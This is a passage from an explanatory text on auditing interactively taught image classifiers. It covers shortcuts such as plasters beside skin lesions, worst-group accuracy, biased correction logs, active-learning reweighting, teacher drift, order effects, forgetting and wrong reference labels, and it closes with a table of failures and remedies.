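| Shortcuts removed in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given here | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given here | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | at least 98.2% | at least 98.2% | 98.2% |

This can happen even if the remaining shortcut doesn't become stronger. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points to the lesion, 2 to the plaster and 4 to a ruler, and each can count for or against the right answer. If only the ruler counts against it, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. Removing the plaster's 2 points, which had been offsetting the ruler, lowers the total to −1 and makes the classifier wrong.

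Removing the plaster is still worthwhile, because the worst case improves from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1. Worst-group accuracy also rose in the bird photographs with each shortcut removed. But patients whose photographs contain only a misleading ruler are worse off until someone removes that shortcut too. When Alavi removed four of eight planted shortcuts, for example, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

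Removing all the shortcuts together raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%, but this requires a complete list of them, which a clinic won't have. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that tests for known shortcuts can't establish that a model uses meaningful features. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for handling several shortcuts, also says that researchers don't yet understand how shortcuts interact. Checking the model again after each correction can at least extend the list. In the skin photographs, penalising the coloured patches led Friedrich and colleagues to notice that the network was using dark corners.

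### When the marked region holds real evidence

The teacher can also be wrong about what is irrelevant. If the dermatologist masks everything outside the mole, she removes the influence of the plaster, but also of any redness around the mole that might help with the diagnosis. Masking only the plaster avoids this. Ross and colleagues penalise reliance on marked pixels instead of deleting the pixels, partly because a person's masks may be imprecise. With a penalty, a strongly predictive feature can still have some effect even if it is marked.

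A user can't tell from a loss of accuracy alone whether she has removed too much. When Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to ignore the source tag on horse photographs, its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The correction may have removed useful information, or the test photographs may have contained the same tags. In Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs, which used planted shortcuts, the uncorrected network classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but the animals alone supported an accuracy of only about 73%. Anyone who wants a network that ignores those shortcuts has to accept the lower accuracy.

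Whether a feature counts as evidence can also depend on how people will use the model. A follicle's size is related to its stage, and a model that uses size may count follicles well in ordinary tissue. But the biologists want to compare rats that received a chemical with rats that didn't. If the chemical makes follicles smaller without changing their stage, a model that relies on size will wrongly show a difference in stage.

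## Measuring whether the teaching worked

After several rounds of corrections, the dermatologist's classifier looks right on the photographs she opens. But she chose many of those photographs herself and has spent weeks fixing the errors she found in them. To learn how the classifier will do on new patients, she needs an audit, and its steps have an order because a mistake in an early one spoils the later ones:

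1. Before teaching starts, set aside held-out images, drawn at random from the kind of images the model will meet in use. Keep all photographs of one patient on the same side of the split.
2. Have people label them without seeing the model's suggestions.
3. Count right and wrong outputs separately for each subgroup.
4. Test for every known shortcut by changing only that feature.
5. Compare the result with what another method achieves in the same number of human minutes.

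Testing a model on part of the images the teacher has already labelled can be misleading. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) describes a professional cellist who trained classifiers to recognise her bowing from sensors on the bow. She tried out each version and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers later calculated each version's cross-validation accuracy by repeatedly training on some of the examples and testing on the rest. In four of the six tasks they could compare, versions with higher accuracy tended to get lower ratings (correlations from −0.44 to −0.74).

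In one early training set, every example of one class had the wrong label. The examples were easy to tell apart, so accuracy was high, but the classifier was useless. In other tasks, the player had probably changed something else along with the bowing, such as which string she played, and the classifier learned that instead. A test set taken from the same examples has the same flaw, as happened with the plasters. Each correlation was calculated from only a few versions, so the exact values are unreliable.

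Skipping the second step also makes the model look more accurate than it is. The two invented reviewers of suggested labels accepted 931 and 951 of 1,000 suggestions, although only 900 were right. If their labels served as the reference, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 93.1% with the first reviewer and 95.1% with the second, who was less careful.

### Accuracy in the worst group

Suppose the dermatologist tests her classifier on 1,000 held-out photographs:

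| Group | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, plaster | 446 of 450 | 99.1% | 98–100% |
| Benign, no plaster | 423 of 450 | 94.0% | 91–96% |
| Malignant, no plaster | 72 of 90 | 80.0% | 71–87% |
| Malignant, plaster | 3 of 10 | 30.0% | 11–60% |
| All | 944 of 1,000 | 94.4% | 93–96% |

Overall accuracy is 94.4%, but a program that always outputs "benign" would get 90%. Worst-group accuracy is 30%. That group contains only ten photographs, 1% of the total, so getting all ten wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by just 0.3 points.

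Even with only ten photographs, the dermatologist can conclude that the classifier does worse on malignant lesions with a plaster than on those without, because the accuracy interval for the first group ends at 60% and the interval for the second starts at 71%. But she can't conclude that it misses most cancers beside a plaster, since an accuracy of 55% is also compatible with her result.

She also can't use these ten photographs to show that a repair worked. Suppose the repaired classifier gets six right, the original three and three more. McNemar's exact test, which she used to check her own labels for drift, gives a p-value of 0.25. To know the group's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, she needs roughly 80 photographs from the group. A random sample would need 8,000 photographs to include that many, so she should collect extra ones from this group. She can then calculate overall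 accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of ordinary patients.

The classifier's probabilities can reveal progress that a count of right answers misses. Sporring suggests taking, for each audit image, the probability that each version of the model gives to the correct label, and averaging

log₂(new probability ÷ old probability)

If a correction raises the probability of "malignant" for one melanoma from 1% to 40%, the model still outputs "benign", but the image contributes a gain of 5.3 bits. A positive average gain over representative images means the new version predicts better by this measure. If the dermatologist uses the average to choose between versions, she needs a fresh set of images to measure the version she chose.

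The teacher should define any groups of test images she wants to compare before looking at the results, because some groups can score badly by chance. If a classifier is 80% accurate on every kind of image and she divides the test into 20 groups of ten, there is about an even chance that at least one group will score 50% or lower.

A real gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. For example, patients with plasters may all come from a clinic with a poor camera. She can check whether the plaster is the cause by pasting a plaster, and separately a neutral patch, into the 90 malignant photographs that have no plaster. This also gives her nine times as many images as the original plaster group. After each repair she should repeat both the group counts and the edits, because the model may now rely on a different shortcut.

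### Equal human effort

A better classifier is a good reason to choose interactive teaching over ordinary labelling only if the two took a similar amount of work. Researchers often measure work in clicks, which leaves out the time people spend looking.

In an invented example, a click takes 2 seconds and inspecting an image takes 14. Labeling an image then takes 20 seconds with a tool that needs three clicks and 32 seconds with one that needs nine. The first tool saves two thirds of the clicks but only 37.5% of the time. In four hours, a person can finish 720 images with the first and 450 with the second. A fair way to compare the tools is to train one model on the 720 images and another on the 450, then measure both on the same held-out images.

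The measured time should include everything a person has to do or wait for, such as learning the interface, checking outputs that turn out to be right, and waiting for the model to update. Even careful studies leave some of this out. The timings for the 933 hearts outlined in RootPainter3D included inspection, but Sporring notes that they excluded periods of inactivity lasting 20 seconds or more. Some of those periods were surely breaks, but a physician may also spend 20 seconds thinking about a difficult border.

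Total time also doesn't show which part of a tool saves time. In a study by Shaeri and colleagues that Sporring summarises, 12 people corrected 20 images each. They took 24 seconds per image with a new interface, 54 seconds with clicks and 95 seconds when they labelled pixels. Because the new interface changed editing, feedback, model fitting and the reuse of corrections on similar images at once, a designer can't tell from these times which feature to copy, though a buyer can still use them to compare the tools.

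Each participant should ideally use both methods on different but comparable images, with half starting on each method. If the aim is to predict how other people will do, the number of participants matters more than the number of images. Four people who correct 500 images each provide four comparisons between methods, not 2,000. Measuring the models after one, two and four hours also helps, because a method that starts slowly may overtake the other.

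### Why a correction log isn't a test set

The software has stored all of the dermatologist's corrections, and it would be convenient to read the model's error rate from them. But these are only the errors that she saw, noticed and marked. If she marks nothing but real errors, then

share of places marked = share that are wrong × chance that she marks an error

The log records only the corrections she made, so it can't separate the model's error rate from the share of errors she marks. In the earlier example, she corrected 42 of 1,000 stretches of border, or 4.2%. The model could be wrong on 10% of the stretches while she marks 42% of its errors, or wrong on 5% while she marks 84%. If her corrections become rarer during the afternoon, the model may have improved, or she may be tired and missing more errors.

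Sporring proposes auditing a random sample of the places the person saw but left unmarked. Suppose a colleague outlines 200 of the 958 untouched stretches without seeing the model's outline and finds 12 errors, or 6%. That suggests about 57 errors among all the untouched stretches, with a 95% interval of roughly 33 to 98. The dermatologist is therefore catching between roughly 30% and 56% of the model's errors. She couldn't have learned this from the log.

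Images chosen by active learning are a biased sample too, but a program can correct for this if it records how likely it was to pick each one. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that such samples make a model look worse than it is, because the program picks difficult images. They give the m-th labelled image the weight

v = 1 + [(N − M) ÷ (N − m)] × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

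where N is the number of images in the pool, M is the number labelled, and q is the probability with which the program picked this image from those remaining. With purely random selection, every weight is 1. An image that the program was more likely to pick gets a lower weight.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are difficult and the model gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 2% of the other 900. Its true error rate is 5.8%. If the program samples 50 images from each group, the expected number of errors is 20 + 1 = 21 in 100 images, or 21%. Difficult images were five times as likely to be sampled as under random selection, so their weights average about 0.2, while the easy images' weights average about 1.8. The corrected estimate is (0.2 × 20 + 1.8 × 1) ÷ 100 = 5.8%, which matches the true rate.

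This weighting works only if every image had some chance of being selected. A program that always takes the most uncertain images may never pick a photo of a melanoma beside a plaster. Weighting can't account for errors on images that were never selected, so the corrected estimate of the error rate will be too low. A project can avoid this by picking some images at random. The selection probabilities for a correction log are unknown, because the software can't record whether a person looked at a particular edge.

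A better estimate of the error doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues also used the weights in training, a simple linear model improved, but neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing did about the same or slightly worse. This is because two biases partly cancel out. A network fits its training images better than new ones, which makes its error look too small, while difficult training images make the error look too large. The weights remove only the second bias and leave the first, so they are more useful for testing a network than for training it.

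### How accurate teachers think their model is

A teacher without an audit has to rely on her impression of the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested how giving corrections affects that impression. They analysed the answers of 153 people who reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. Everyone said whether each output was right, but only some people could also fix the boxes. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections.

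Honeycutt and colleagues fixed the system's outputs in advance. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, so everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images. People who made corrections judged the system less accurate and trusted it less, even when it improved. The researchers had expected people to trust an improving system more if they had helped correct it.

Fixing an error may make it more memorable than noting it. But the people who made corrections also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly updated, which may have annoyed them. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of waiting.

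Teachers can also overestimate accuracy. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) tested people's impressions of a sentence classifier that was 73% accurate. People estimated its accuracy at 66% when it made mistakes on easy sentences and at 78% when it made them on sentences that were impossible to classify. A dermatologist may similarly forgive errors on blurred photographs, even though those errors harm patients just as much.

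These errors of judgement matter most when the teacher decides whether to stop. If she opens 20 random photographs and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. If 1% of all the photographs show a malignant lesion beside a plaster, there is also an 82% chance that none of the 20 does.

The more often a teacher tests a classifier, the more likely she is to see a lucky result. A classifier that is always 90% accurate has a 12% chance of getting 20 photographs in a row right. If she tests up to ten batches of 20 and stops at the first perfect one, she has a 73% chance of seeing a perfect batch, even though the classifier hasn't improved. She should decide beforehand how many images to test and what result is good enough. A project that needs continuous checks can use confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to stay valid however often someone looks at them. Sporring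 points out that confidence sequences still require representative images.

### When the teacher adapts to the model

The model's outputs affect what the teacher does next, and the teacher's response changes the model. Amershi and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult to separate the teacher's influence on the result from the model's. A successful session therefore shows only that a particular person succeeded with a particular model. Showing that a method works for other people requires testing it with several teachers.

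Fiebrink and colleagues saw teachers change their strategy to suit the model. Ten of 21 students building gesture-controlled instruments said they had learned to give clearer examples, such as tilting a sensor all the way instead of halfway. Clearer examples help the model distinguish the gestures, but they can also inflate the score on a test made from the same examples. A dermatologist who learned to supply only textbook moles would also see her score rise, and testing the model on ordinary photographs would show her how much it had really improved.

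Some teachers also changed the goal. Twelve students chose different gestures after the model failed to learn the first ones or did something useful that they hadn't expected. This was sensible because they were designing instruments for themselves. But if a dermatologist redefines "irregular border" as whatever her classifier recognises easily, accuracy rises under the new definition and may fall under the one her colleagues use. She can detect this by scoring the classifier against both the original written definition and the current one. She can also check whether her own labelling has changed by relabelling some earlier images, mixed unmarked among new ones.

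Her standard for a good output can also depend on what the model has done recently. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, fairly well or very well. In the third, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. People scored its first step from −50, for severe punishment, to 50, for high praise:

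| Earlier behaviour | Median score for the same step |
| --- | --- |
| Bad | +24 |
| Fairly well | −23.5 |
| Very well | −18 |

People evidently judged the step against what the dog usually did. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as the value of an action minus the average value of the learner's current behaviour. If people judge outlines in the same way, an outline with a Dice score of 0.80 will seem good when the model usually gets 0.60 and poor when it usually gets 0.90.

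This would make a teacher too lenient early on and stricter later. Early approvals would put poor outlines into the training set, and the number of corrections would understate the model's later improvement. The experiment didn't involve images, so we don't know how strong the effect is with them. A project can find out by having the teacher grade early and late outputs in random order, without knowing which version of the model produced each one.

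### Order and forgetting

Two teachers can make the same judgements about the same images and still get different results because they took the images in a different order. Torpey and colleagues' simulated tests showed this effect, and *Learning What To Ask For When* (2026) gives its size. They ran sets of ten medical images in 100 random orders each, with completed images as examples for later ones. The table gives the gap in average Dice, on a scale of 0 to 100, between an order at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th:

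| Examples passed on | Clicks per image | Smallest gap in ten datasets | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's completed masks | 5 | 0.48 | 3.75 |
| Model's completed masks | 20 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Reference masks | 5 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Order mattered less when each image received more clicks. The largest gap, on a dental dataset, shrank from 3.75 to 0.88 points when the program passed on reference masks instead of the model's own, so most of the order effect there seems to come from early errors that affect later images. It makes sense to correct the first few images especially carefully.

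*MultiverSeg* (2024), which presents the segmentation system used in these tests, supports this advice. More examples improved the system's outlines, but one more round of scribbles on the current image typically helped more than doubling the number of examples did.

Order effects can make a method look better or worse, so a comparison based on one order is weak evidence. A project should run several random orders and report the spread. For models that retrain, Sporring suggests replaying the same set of corrections in different orders with the same amount of computing. This isolates the effect of order on the model but can't show which corrections a person would have made after seeing different outputs.

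Retraining can also undo earlier corrections. The teacher is unlikely to notice, because she is looking at new images, where the model may be getting better. Suppose version 3 of the classifier gets 48 of her first 50 corrected photographs right and version 10 gets only 39. Version 10 has lost some of what she taught it, even if its overall accuracy has risen. She can detect this loss by testing every new version on the old corrections, and may be able to prevent it by mixing some of them into each round of training. Because the model has trained on the old corrections, they measure only what it has retained.

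An error can reappear for reasons other than forgetting. The software may be showing output from an older version of the model, the image may be ambiguous, or one of the teacher's labels may be wrong.

### Errors in the reference labels

So far, the audit has treated the labels on the held-out images as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and people checked them. The estimate is a minimum because the program is unlikely to flag a wrong label that matches the model's prediction.

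In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining answers counted as mistakes for leading ImageNet classifiers and judged that nearly half weren't mistakes. The 2026 relabelling of four object detection datasets found that objects missing from the labels are also still a problem.

Wrong labels can push a score in either direction. If they are unrelated to the model's own errors, they usually lower it. With two categories and a share r of wrong labels,

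measured accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r

where a is the true accuracy. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and one that is really 97% accurate scores 92.3%. Differences between models shrink as well, to 90% of their true size.

If the labels and the model share the same errors, the score is too high. For example, the dermatologist's classifier was scored as correct for calling 446 photographs with plasters benign, but nine of them might show cancers that the labellers missed. Overall accuracy would then fall only from 94.4% to 93.5%, but accuracy on the worst group, cancers beside a plaster, would fall from 30% (3 of 10) to 16% (3 of 19).

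Reviewing only the model's apparent mistakes can't reveal cases where the model and the label are both wrong. It can only raise the score, because nobody checks the labels that agree with the model. If half of the classifier's 56 apparent errors turned out to be wrong labels, its accuracy would rise to 97.2%. But if 3% of the 944 agreements were shared errors, it would fall back to 94.4%. The dermatologist should have colleagues review a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements, without telling them which is which. In a group of ten photographs, they should review every label, since correcting one changes the group's accuracy by about ten points.

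### Failures, tests and remedies

| Failure | Visible sign | Test | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator drift | Similar images have different labels | Hidden repeats, with changes counted in each direction | Relabel under one written definition, or shorten sessions if people are tired |
| Over-trust in suggested labels | Few changes and high agreement | A random sample labelled without suggestions | Ask for a label before showing the suggestion |
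| Missing objects | Every box on the screen looks right | A full search of some blank images | Make finding objects a separate task |
| Shortcut | Often none, or low accuracy in one group | Change one feature and compare with a control edit | Add the missing combinations or correct the model's reasons |
| Misleading heatmap | The bright patch is where the teacher expects it | A planted shortcut and a clean control model | Test with edited images |
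| Another shortcut takes over | One group improves and another gets worse | Repeat the group counts and edits after each repair | Correct known shortcuts together |
| Test images taken from the teaching set | High scores but poor results in use | An independent random sample | Set images aside before teaching starts |
| Goal shifts to suit the model | The teacher is satisfied but colleagues aren't | Score against the original and current definitions | Agree on one definition and relabel |
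| Standard rises as the model improves | Corrections don't become rarer | Grade early and late outputs in random order | Use a written standard with examples |
| Order effects | Results differ between sessions | Several random orders | Correct early images carefully and report the spread |
| Forgetting | Old errors return | Run each version on earlier corrections | Mix old corrections into training |
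| Stopping too soon | A run of images without errors | A fresh random sample, plus extra images from rare groups | Fix the sample size and passing score beforehand |
| Wrong reference labels | Experts reject some of the model's "errors" | Blind review of agreements and disagreements | Correct the labels and keep several for ambiguous images |
| Unequal effort | Fewer clicks but little time saved | Time whole sessions, including inspection | Compare models after equal human minutes |
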